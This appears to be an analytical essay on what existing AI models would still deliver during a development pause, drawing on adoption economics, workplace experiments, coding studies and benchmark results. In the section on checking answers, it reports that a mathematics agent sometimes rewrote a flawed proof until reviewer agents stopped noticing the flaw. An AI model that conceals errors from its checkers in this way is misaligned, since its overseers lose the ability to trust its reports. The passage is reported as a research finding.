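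Since the accounts leave these assets out, the economists infer their size from share prices. If investors value a firm at far more than its recorded assets, the difference may reflect unrecorded ones. Earlier research had found that a dollar of computer equipment was associated with up to 12 dollars of market value. Adjusting for the unrecorded assets that accompany computers and software raises American productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9 per cent above the official figure. For AI itself, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found small but growing effects. The method relies on investors valuing firms correctly, and a high share price can also come from market power or excessive optimism.

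If AI is following a J-curve, current profits understate what existing models are worth, and some of the return on money already spent would arrive during a pause. But a failed investment looks the same as a promising one in its early years, so low profits today are not evidence of high profits later. Firms are also spending some of this money because they expect better models. For example, a firm may redesign an office around a system that it expects to be reliable next year, and much of that investment would be wasted if the system never arrived.

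### Motors and computers kept improving

The main weakness of all three arguments is that earlier technologies improved while they spread. Brynjolfsson and colleagues include improvement over time in their definition of a general-purpose technology. Offices in 2000 had much better computers than offices in 1980, so nobody can say how much of the later gain came from better computers and how much from learning to use them. A long lag therefore doesn't show that a technology that had stopped improving would eventually have produced the same gains.

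American farmers adopted tractors slowly between 1910 and 1960, and many economists saw this as a sign of obstacles to adoption. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, show that a simple model without such obstacles predicts the same pace, because tractors were still improving and horses remained competitive until farm wages rose. About 96 per cent of the tractors built from 1917 to 1928 had wheels set at a fixed width, which suited ploughing but not weeding between rows of maize or cotton. *Scale versus scope in the diffusion of new technology* (2018) finds that growth in the number of users explains only part of the tractor's spread. If manufacturers had frozen the design in 1920, many farmers would have had to keep their horses for weeding these crops.

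The standard equation for diffusion separates the speed of adoption from its limit. The share of potential users who have adopted a technology by time t is

Y(t) = δ₁ / (1 + e^−(δ₂ + δ₃t))

where δ₃ is the speed, δ₂ sets the starting point and δ₁ is the share that will eventually adopt. This gives an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, steepens and then levels off at δ₁. A freeze leaves people free to move along the curve, but better models could raise its ceiling. Suppose that 20 per cent of firms use AI today, that existing models would eventually suit 40 per cent, and that better ones would suit 80 per cent. The table shows the percentage using AI after different periods, for a slow speed (δ₃ = 0.1) and a fast one (δ₃ = 0.3).

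| Years | Slow, frozen models | Slow, better models | Fast, frozen models | Fast, better models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 23 | 26 | 30 |
| 5 | 25 | 28 | 33 | 48 |
| 10 | 29 | 38 | 38 | 70 |

With slow diffusion, a two-year freeze barely changes the number of users, even though better models would double the maximum number. The freeze reduces the number of users by nearly half after ten years of fast diffusion. The table covers only the number of users, but better models would also be worth more to the firms that already use AI.

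A pause could also speed up adoption, because firms may put off adopting a model if they expect a better one soon. Suppose a firm plans five years ahead, reorganising its work around a model costs 100, and switching models later would mean reorganising again. Today's model would save the firm 30 a year, and next year's would save 60. Adopting now yields 150 − 100 = 50, while waiting a year yields 240 − 100 = 140, so the firm waits. During a pause, it would adopt at once and gain 50. A survey would then show faster adoption even though the firm was worse off. If today's model saved only 15 a year, the firm would not adopt it even during a pause, because the total saving of 75 would be less than the cost of reorganising.

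The model that Comin and Hobijn fitted to their data assumes that a production method becomes cheaper to adopt, relative to the profit it brings, as it falls further behind the world's best. If inventors stopped improving the best methods, nothing would fall further behind, so in this model a country 20 years behind would mostly stay there. It might catch up a little, because a firm's new equipment would no longer become obsolete. But Comin and Hobijn chose this cost formula partly because it lets the model economy grow at a steady rate. They did not base it on observations of a technology that had stopped improving, so the lags they estimated are weak evidence of how such a technology would spread.

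Oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of sugar, salts and water that treats dehydration from diarrhoea, changed unusually little for an important technology as it spread. The World Health Organization recommended essentially one formula from 1975 until 2002, while use of the therapy spread through much of the developing world. The three-point seat belt also changed little in the decades after Volvo introduced it in 1959, but most American drivers began wearing belts only after states started to require it in the 1980s. Both technologies saved many lives long after their inventors had finished the main work. However, both already did their one job well when they began to spread, so they are a better guide to narrow AI that reads mammograms than to a general assistant that still makes mistakes.

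### How much people use AI now

ChatGPT grew from one million users in 2022 to more than 800 million a week by January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026). Companies have adopted AI more slowly. The share of firms telling the US Census Bureau that they used AI rose from 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026, with the question unchanged. At that rate, 6 points a year, it would reach half in early 2031. This is faster than electric motors spread, but the comparison overstates AI's lead because David measured the share of factory power that motors supplied, whereas a firm that uses AI for one small task counts as a full user.

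McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Yet the share of respondents who reported any effect on profit stayed at 37 per cent. The effects may have grown at firms that already had some, but this figure gives no sign that the benefits are reaching more companies.

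OpenAI has tried to measure the capability overhang. *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it in terms of the value people get from AI, but OpenAI measures how much reasoning the model does for each user. A model works through a hard question in text before answering, and OpenAI counts the tokens, or short pieces of text, that this takes. Among subscribers to the same $20 plan, a user at the 95th percentile consumes seven times as many of these tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message.

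OpenAI compared more than 70 countries and found that subscribers in the leading ones use three times as many reasoning tokens per person as those in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam rank highest, so income does not explain the ranking. But 20 dollars a month is a large expense in a poor country, and OpenAI acknowledges that subscribers there may be unusually keen. The gaps are widest for coding. Users in Singapore send more than three times as many coding messages as the average user in a typical country, while the leading countries are only 46 per cent ahead for information and creative media.

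OpenAI's estimates may exaggerate what other users are missing, although the company calls them conservative because they leave out its most advanced users. A programmer who asks hard questions all day uses more reasoning than a teacher who wants a letter proofread, but the teacher would gain nothing from using seven times as much. Any widely used product has some customers who use it far more than the median. The ratio compares users with each other, not with what the model could do for them, and OpenAI concedes that it is an imperfect proxy. The share of users who have never tried a feature is better evidence of neglect. Among active users whose employers pay for the company's business version, 19 per cent have never used data analysis and 14 per cent have never used a reasoning model.

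OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it earns more when people believe they should use its products more heavily. Its report promotes OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments training, data centres and AI for schools and hospitals. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who heads the programme, launched the report with a warning in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) that some countries risk falling behind. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar described the sevenfold difference in tokens as seven times the "intelligence". Fidji Simo, also at OpenAI, predicts in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that the leader in AI will be whoever makes frontier research useful to customers. This commercial interest does not make the figures wrong.

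### Are firms slow, or are they waiting?

Organisations may make little use of AI because they are slow to adopt new technology. If so, existing models could keep delivering new benefits for years, and a pause would do little harm. But firms may instead have looked at the models and decided to wait for more reliable ones, which a pause would delay.

A firm may sensibly wait even when a model is nearly good enough. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task without error only 82 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds 98 per cent of the time. A firm that needs at least 95 per cent could not use the first agent but might rebuild a department around the second. A scaffold that checks each step might close some of this gap.

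A finance professor and former governor of India's central bank, writing in Mint, observes that AI may be solving famous problems in mathematics, but his own bank still has no chatbot that can reliably sort out a funds transfer. He thinks mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly and that the abilities they can use are still modest. Either could explain his bank's trouble, since the model may be too unreliable or the bank may never have connected it properly to its payment records. He also mentions Ode, a joint venture through which Anthropic places its engineers in companies outside the technology industry. If those engineers can build a good chatbot with a model the bank could already have bought, the obstacle was the bank's organisation rather than the model's abilities.

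Economists can explain past delays in adopting technology without assuming that firms were slow to act, so those delays do not settle whether existing AI would deliver most of its benefits during a pause. Stokey (2018), in *Technology Diffusion*, reviews 12 industrial innovations and reports that profitability and cost account very well for how fast firms adopted them. By that logic, many firms don't use AI because it is not yet profitable for them. This may be because the model makes too many errors or because reorganising is expensive. Only the cost of reorganising is likely to fall much during a pause, as suppliers and consultants learn from their first customers.

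McKinsey's figures also fit both explanations. The share of large firms scaling up agents rose by 13 percentage points in a year, so they are clearly not all waiting. But profits could be lagging because these firms are still paying for the redesign, as in the J-curve, or because their staff spend the time saved on correcting the agents' mistakes.

Researchers could survey firms that do not use AI to find out why. A lack of skills, money or management time would suggest that slow organisations are holding back adoption, while errors by the AI would suggest that the models are. The most common answer might well be that AI isn't relevant to the business, which is hard to interpret when the firm has never tried it. Firms that tried AI and gave it up would give more useful answers because they know what went wrong. Researchers could also ask them whether a later model led them to start using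 AI again.

Changes in use after a new model is released would be better evidence of why firms delay adoption than the reasons they give. If firms are waiting for reliability, use should rise most in the tasks at which the new model improved most. If organisations are slow to change how they work, use should grow at about the same rate regardless of the release. Researchers would have to allow for price cuts and publicity, and frequent releases make the effect of any one of them hard to isolate. They would also need to follow firms for a year or more, because even firms that were waiting for a better model need time to adopt it.

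Comparing similar firms that use the same model would avoid the problem of overlapping releases. Suppose two insurers handle the same kinds of claims with the same model, but one cuts its costs by a fifth and the other saves nothing. The model is evidently good enough to produce savings, and the second insurer could copy the first during a pause. If even the best-run insurers save little, better organisation is unlikely to help the rest. OpenAI's comparison of heavy and median users is a crude version of this test, but it does not match people by occupation or measure what they gained. An experiment would be even more reliable. Anthropic, for example, could offer its engineers' help to a random half of the companies that apply, then compare the two groups before either switched to a newer model.

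## Workplace experiments with older and newer models

Comparing similar firms can show how much of a model's value goes unused, but to measure how much a better model would add, researchers have to give similar workers models of different ages. Most workplace studies only compare people who have one particular model with people who have none. They show the benefits workers would keep during a pause, but not the additional benefits they would miss without newer models.

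### Customer support with an early model

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond ran the best-known of these studies. They examined 5,179 customer support agents, according to the review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). The agents received an AI assistant at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved about 14 per cent more issues per hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Novices improved by up to 34 per cent, *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025) reports, while the most skilled agents gained little.

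The pattern suggests that the assistant spread the best agents' habits to everyone else. If so, the benefit would last through a pause, because call centres keep hiring novices who haven't learned those habits. The assistant also used an early model, which *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) dates to 2020 or 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

A field experiment in Alibaba's customer service had more mixed results. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that AI help shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but did not reduce the number of customers who came back within three days, which suggests that it did not solve more problems. The AI also disrupted the work of the best agents. The experiment tested only one model, so it is unclear whether a better one would have solved more problems.

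### Translators with 13 different models

Merali, an economist at Yale, varied the model in an experiment with 300 professionals, who translated from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text unaided and then five more, either with one of 13 models, which Merali assigned at random, or with no AI. Experienced translators graded the results, and high grades earned a bonus.

Translators with access to any of the models took 31 per cent less time than those without AI. Each tenfold increase in the FLOP used to train the model cut the time by a further 12.3 per cent and raised grades by a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. This reduction in time was about 9 per cent in a regression on the logarithm of time. Each tenfold increase cut the time by 21.1 per cent for people who had been slow on the text they translated without AI, compared with 4.9 per cent for people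 who had been fast.

Merali also estimates how much of the gain an older model would have delivered. Training the customer support model took on the order of 10^23 FLOP, and training the largest model in the experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took about a hundred times as much. A model trained with the smaller amount of compute would give translators 54.9 per cent of the gain they got from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This approximates a retained share, but only for one kind of work at one moment. Frontier training compute has recently grown about sixfold a year, so a hundredfold increase takes about two and a half years. After a freeze of that length, translators would be getting a little over half the benefit they could have had. Larger models also tend to be newer, so part of the effect Merali attributes to compute may come from better methods.

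### Consultants, analysts and managers

In a second experiment, described in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), Merali again assigned 13 models at random, this time to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, with a control group that had no AI. The tasks, which took about 26 minutes on average, included correcting a junior colleague's report, analysing data and preparing slides. Each year of progress in the models reduced the time a task took by about 8 per cent. Merali attributes 56 per cent of this reduction to more training compute and 44 per cent to better algorithms.

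To get this split, Merali first estimated that a tenfold increase in compute reduces task time by about 6 per cent. At the rate compute was growing, that comes to 4.8 per cent a year. Subtracting this from the total of 8.3 per cent leaves 3.5 per cent, which Merali counts as algorithmic progress, although it would also include any improvement in how people use the models. A full freeze would forgo both parts, but a compute cap that left algorithmic research legal might forgo only the gains from compute. The split is very uncertain because, among people who used AI, the effect of compute was too small to distinguish from chance.

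The 8 per cent figure is also imprecise. Its standard error implies a range from about half a per cent to 15 per cent a year. It may also overstate the loss from a pause, because the regression includes the people without AI and treats them as if they had a model from November 2022. Some of the apparent yearly progress therefore comes from having AI at all, a benefit that a pause would preserve.

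Merali's experiment probably understates what newer models can do. It ran between May and July 2025 and used ordinary chatbots that had little access to other software. Newer models saved 10.7 per cent a year on purely analytical tasks, but only 4.8 per cent on tasks that required several steps and outside tools, and the smaller effect could be due to chance. Developers have since made much more progress on agents that can carry out such steps themselves.

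When the models did the analytical tasks alone, the larger ones earned much higher grades, and the best averaged 5 to 6 points out of 7. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.3 with it, whether they had a weak model or a strong one. They improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' drafts worse. For this kind of work, a better model would not have raised the quality of what people handed in, but people with strong models would have done better by changing the drafts less. People could use this untapped capability during a pause. However, the tasks were short and self-contained, and an employee who knows the client may have better reasons to change a draft.

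### Three years with the same model

Suppose a report takes an analyst 80 minutes without AI and 60 minutes with today's model. Without a pause, a new model each year would cut the time by another 8 per cent. During a pause, the time would stay at 60 minutes.

| Year | Minutes with the frozen model | Minutes with the newest model | Extra minutes per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 55.2 | 4.8 |
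| 2 | 60 | 50.8 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 60 | 46.7 | 13.3 |

An analyst who writes one report a year saves 60 minutes in total with the frozen model and about 87 with the newest ones, so the frozen model retains 69 per cent of the time savings. If analysts spend the saved time writing more reports, it retains 58 per cent of the extra reports. The uncertainty about yearly progress matters more than the choice of measure. A report in the third year would take 37 or 59 minutes with the newest model, depending on which end of the range for yearly progress is used.

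The example assumes that the analyst gains no more from the frozen model in the third year than in the first. Practice or better software around the model would reduce the loss.

Merali extends the results to the American economy with Acemoglu's task-based method. If AI raises productivity on those tasks by 81 per cent today and models keep improving at the same rate, the economy's productivity rises by about 20 per cent over a decade. If the gain on those tasks stays at 81 per cent, the economy's productivity rises by about 9 per cent, so existing models would preserve a little under half of the increase.

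But 81 per cent is the increase in average earnings per minute, which a few people who finish very quickly can raise a lot. The average time per task fell by only 6 to 9 per cent, which could be due to chance. If today's models save 9 per cent of the time and new ones would save another 8 per cent each year, existing models would preserve only about 15 per cent of the gain over a decade. A small benefit from today's models therefore makes a pause look worse, if progress would otherwise continue at the same rate.

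### Why faster coding has not produced much more software

Software development is a good place to test Jones's argument about bottlenecks because developers record each stage of their work. They save small sets of changes to the code as commits, open pull requests to ask colleagues to review changes and add them to the project, and publish finished versions for users as releases.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers one year earlier. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised commits by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that write code alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and agents that work unattended brought it to 180 per cent. Yet releases rose by only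 30 per cent. In four large app marketplaces, more new apps appeared, but total use of new apps did not rise.

According to *Who is using AI to code?*, a dataset published in January 2026, AI writes an estimated 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States but has raised developers' output of code by only 3.6 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a chain of production in which people review and combine what AI has written. In simplified form, with everything measured relative to its level before AI, one link of the chain is

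Y = [s·x^(−3) + (1 − s)]^(−1/3)

where Y is finished output, x is the amount of code and s is the share of costs that went into writing it. The exponents come from the economists' estimate that code and human effort are very poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If writing code was half the cost, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21 per cent. Ten times as much code raises it by 26 per cent, and no amount of code can raise it further. A better model that only wrote more code would then add almost nothing.

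*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Part of that increase came from company-wide changes, and the study's main estimate is that AI increased pull requests by a factor of 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates, one of which was not statistically significant.

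Each reviewer at the firm had to handle about twice as many pull requests. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from 19 to 84 per cent. The researchers found no increase in the proportion of changes that developers later reversed, so the shift to AI review had not caused an obvious drop in quality. This is encouraging for anyone limited to existing models, because the firm relieved its review bottleneck with models it already had. But reversals are a crude measure that misses many defects, and the researchers could not tell how much the extra code was worth. In the firm's older code, AI raised the number of pull requests by only about 12 per cent, which could be due to chance.

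If review and demand limit output, the yearly gains in Merali's experiments overstate the benefits lost in a freeze. However, a better model may relieve the bottleneck by writing code that needs less checking or by doing more of the later stages itself. In the GitHub data, autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10 per cent, compared with 30 per cent once developers also had agents. If AI had stopped at the autocomplete of 2022, developers would have kept a third of the gain in releases but only about a fifth of the gain in commits. The estimate for releases depends heavily on one product. Adopters of Claude Code published 29 per cent more releases, while adopters of OpenAI's Codex published hardly any more, although the two groups may have differed in skill.

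### Do users improve, or do the models?

A freeze would stop models from improving, but people could keep learning to use them, so it matters whether the growing gains have come from better models or from practice. Demirer and colleagues studied developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Its effect on their commits had levelled off by the autumn of 2025, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.5, in November. Early users of autocomplete in 2022, whose tool ran on the same model throughout, did not become more productive with practice after the first few weeks. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models produced most of the later gains.

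At the software firm, the gain from AI was about 12 per cent when a developer started using it and grew with use. This could be because practice matters a good deal or because productive developers use AI more. Several new models came out while the developers were gaining experience, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of the new models from that of experience. When they tested for a jump in August 2025, a month without a release, they found one as large as those that followed real releases. This is a reason to be cautious about the GitHub result too, since a new model's release can coincide with other changes in how people work.

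A randomised trial by Becker and colleagues in 2025 found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 19 per cent slower. The later gains could come from better models, but the developers, their projects and the study methods also differed. A company could test whether newer models make the difference by keeping a random half of its developers on one model for a year while giving the other half every new release.

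### Whole projects that older models could not finish

In all these experiments, a person could have done the work without AI. Newer models can also provide a different kind of benefit by completing projects that older ones could not. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, built a test of this ability at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. It has 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, or about 25 hours and $600 each. An AI agent attempts each project from beginning to end, and human evaluators judge whether the result is at least as good as a professional's.

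When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects, or 6 of the 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 per cent, or 38 projects, in July 2026. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives 16.1 per cent. A freeze in October 2025 would have held back most of this improvement, but perhaps not all of it, because the Center for AI Safety also gave the newer models a better scaffold, which engineers could have built during a pause. Running the older models in the new scaffold would show how much of the improvement came from training.

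The improvement could determine whether using AI is worthwhile for the client. If checking a finished project takes an hour, a client using an agent that succeeds 2.5 per cent of the time would spend an average of 40 hours checking to get one acceptable project, more than the 25 hours a freelancer would need to do it. With an agent that succeeds 15.8 per cent of the time, the client would spend about six hours. Merali's experiments can't detect this kind of gain because every participant submits the work themselves.

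The index gives no credit for partly finished work, so it probably exaggerates the difference between old and new models. An architect might get a lot of help from a model that cannot produce acceptable drawings alone. The projects are also easier to hand over than most work. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this index and two similar ones are well defined and largely self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean AI could replace a whole profession.

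Fable 5 failed on the other 202 projects. A pause would delay AI's ability to do any that need a better model. Freelancers could still do all of them in the meantime, so clients would get the work but miss the savings in cost and time.

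## Getting more from an unchanged model

A better scaffold, like the one that may have raised scores on the Remote Labor Index, is one of several ways to get more from a finished model during a pause. The easiest is a better prompt, for example one that includes a few solved problems. Engineers can also connect the model to tools such as a search engine, or build a scaffold that divides a project among several copies of it. They can run it many times on the same problem and have a checker pick the best answer, or let it reason longer before answering. These methods use only inference, whereas light post-training, often on examples from one field, changes the weights.

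| Form of pause | Methods that use only inference | Light post-training |
|---|---|---|
| All company compute goes to customers' inference | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Compute cap | Allowed, but limits on research may cover new scaffolds | Depends on how inspectors count FLOP |
| Ban on AI that improves AI | Allowed outside AI research | Allowed in fields such as biology |
| Hardwired pause | Allowed with approved models | Impossible on chips with built-in weights |

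Whether a compute cap would allow further training of an existing model depends on whether the original training counts toward the limit. If a developer trained a model with 10^26 FLOP and uses another 10^23 to teach it radiology, the new run is well below MIRI's limit of 10^24, but the model is already over the limit if inspectors add the two together. Lawmakers would also have to define how much additional training counts as "light". In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on the initial training.

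The ban on AI that improves AI also has a grey area. *Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause* (2026) warns that developers could argue AI research exercises also help a model with biology, and then "accidentally" produce the kind of system the ban was meant to prevent.

### Gains expressed as training compute

A better prompt and a better search tool improve different things, so it is hard to say which helps more. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such methods on one scale, which they call the compute-equivalent gain. If developers trained a model with C FLOP, and would have needed C′ FLOP to reach the same score without the new method, then

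compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

One of their examples uses Google's PaLM model. On a set of school maths problems, prompting the version with 62 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to reason step by step helped more than switching to the version with 540 billion. Google had trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger version took about nine times as much training compute, and the prompting was equivalent to roughly that increase. Training compute has recently grown about sixfold a year, and at that rate a ninefold increase takes around 15 months. The longer answers took up to ten times as much compute for inference.

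Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Where a method needed post-training, it typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. However, many gains were narrow. Toolformer, a model trained to use tools such as a calculator, a search engine and a translator, had a gain of more than 20 on factual and mathematical questions but did not get significantly better at translation. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's experiments and have little confidence in any single figure.

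If a pause began now, developers could not get these gains again. They already train their models to reason step by step and to use tools, so existing models include much of the gain the survey measured. Even in 2023, Davidson and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting helped newer models less than older ones.

### One model, two harnesses

Recent tests show how much a model's performance still depends on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores in two scaffolds, which testers often call harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

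| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better and cost less in the adapter with reasoning off than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning.

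OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced only a sixth as much output.

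These gains would add little during a pause, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, already use both settings. The Standard harness mostly shows how badly a model can perform when it loses its earlier reasoning. Better training also seems to have mattered more than better software. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and its successor, Astra, scored 62.7. Sol scored 38.3 per cent in the better harness, though on a different set of games, which suggests that software alone would have left it well behind Astra.

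Google DeepMind built a more elaborate scaffold for mathematicians. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes a coordinating agent that agrees on goals with the user and assigns them to other agents. Those agents search the literature, write code and attempt proofs, while reviewer agents look for mistakes. The system uses Gemini models with no special training. It solved 23 of the 48 research-level problems (48 per cent) it was tested on from FrontierMath Tier 4, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is based on, solved 19 per cent. Epoch AI ran the test without letting the developers see the problems.

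Part of that gain came from using more compute. Epoch AI normally limits how much text a model can generate on these problems, but the co-mathematician had no such limit and probably cost more to run. Some of its agents also used Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer.

Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that Astra scored 98 per cent on a revised set of Tier 4 problems. If the two sets were equally hard, the scaffold had closed a little over a third of the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Astra. If a pause had begun in May 2026, mathematicians would have kept that improvement, but engineers would have had to close the rest of the gap without a new model.

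### Paying for more attempts

FrontierMath Erdős gives a better idea of what extra spending can buy. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes it as a set of 68 conjectures that nobody had settled by August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them for their importance and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. With one attempt and a budget of $300 per conjecture, Astra settled two, while Sol, Claude Fable 5 and two other models settled none. Further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different scaffolds, raised the total to five and the cost from about $20,000 to over $220,000.

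Including failed attempts, the first two solutions cost about $10,000 each and the other three about $67,000 each. This comparison is a little unfair to the larger budget. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra's prices were not yet public during the original run, so its attempts cost almost twice as much as intended. One of the three later solutions came from that run, for $405, but they did not count it because it was over budget.

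More attempts help most when a model sometimes succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Astra proved two of the conjectures in one of three attempts each. If its chance of proving such a conjecture is one-third per attempt, five attempts will produce at least one proof 87 per cent of the time. Repetition added nothing for two others, which Astra settled at every attempt. It failed in all 172 attempts on another 56. If those 56 are equally hard, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 2 per cent. Most of these conjectures seem to be either easy for Astra or much too hard for it.

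By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many were among over 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month, which it had generated with an unreleased model. A newer model seems to have achieved more than a tenfold increase in spending on Astra did, although OpenAI may have spent much more than Epoch AI.

Sometimes an existing model could have solved a problem, but nobody had asked it to. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, had solved ten open problems. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that the public Claude Fable model reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports his claim but notes that it needs a fair public comparison. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model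 Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes an observer who says that both Sol and Fable had proved one of the ten in their ordinary chat interfaces. In these cases, people already knew that an AI could solve the problem, which helps in deciding where to spend money. Sol and Fable solved none of Bloom's conjectures, when nobody knew whether an AI could.

Drawing on a 2023 study by Epoch AI, Ord estimates that using ten times as much inference on a task improves results roughly as much as 3 to 10 times as much initial training. The gains often level off after inference has grown by a few factors of ten. If training compute grew sixfold a year, it would be 216 times as large after three years. Matching that growth during a pause would take 216 times as much inference per task at the favourable end of Ord's range, and nearly 80,000 times as much at the other end. The first figure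 is close to where the gains often level off, and the second is far beyond it. Neither accounts for the better training methods that developers would also have found in those years.

The cost also limits how many people can benefit. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can do only 1 per cent as many tasks. A university might pay $1,384, the cost of Astra's most expensive solution, to settle a famous conjecture, but an insurer could not spend that much on every claim.

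### Checking the answers

Repeated attempts are useful only if someone can recognise the right answer. If a model is right with probability p, and a checker accepts every right answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones, the chance that an accepted answer is right is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) · f)

If a model is right 5 per cent of the time and the proof checker Lean, which almost never accepts a wrong proof, checks its answers, nearly every answer that passes is right. With a checker that accepts one wrong answer in a hundred, 84 per cent of the accepted answers are right. With a checker that accepts one wrong answer in ten, only 34 per cent are. Running the model more often makes it more likely that some answer will pass, but it does not improve these percentages.

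AI reviewers can also make errors harder to find. Zheng and colleagues found that when an agent could not repair a flawed proof, it sometimes rewrote the argument until the reviewer agents no longer noticed the flaw, though this was fairly rare. In other cases the agents and reviewers never agreed, and the reasoning got worse with each revision.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised Astra's mathematics but warned that cancer research and most real-world decisions lack the clear feedback that mathematics provides, eWeek reports. A chemist could use an existing model to propose a thousand molecules overnight but would still have to test them in the laboratory. Software falls in between, because automatic tests catch many errors but don't show whether customers will want the product. The evidence from mathematics and puzzle games therefore probably overstates how much scaffolds and extra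 inference would help with most other work.

### Would a pause lead to better scaffolds?

Supporters of a pause can reply that today's scaffolds are poor because nobody expects them to last. A hypothetical hospital group could pay $600,000 for a scaffold that checks a model's draft letters against patients' records and saves $50,000 a month. The group would lose $200,000 if a new model made the scaffold unnecessary after eight months, but gain $1.2 million if the scaffold lasted through a three-year pause. The Institute for Progress proposes incentives to move resources into new applications, but its proposal is not evidence that a pause alone would move them.

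Evidence for the reply is mixed. Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how quickly a newer model can overtake an elaborate scaffold. But some scaffolds remain useful when a new model arrives. Google designed the co-mathematician to work with standard commercial models, so it could run on a later Gemini. Keeping the model's reasoning and summarising its history helped Sol and later Astra. Companies therefore already have some reason to invest in scaffolds, and a pause would strengthen that reason most for scaffolds that compensate for one model's weaknesses.

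More investment might also achieve little. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their agent a library of 476,000 mathematics papers and helpers it could delegate work to. In an earlier test on other open conjectures, neither addition had made the agent more accurate than a basic one. A company could test the reply directly by giving engineers a year to improve the scaffold around an old model, then comparing the result with a new model in a simple scaffold. Even if the scaffolds got much better, the hospital group might have preferred a newer model that made fewer mistakes in its letters to begin with.

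### Dangerous uses improve too

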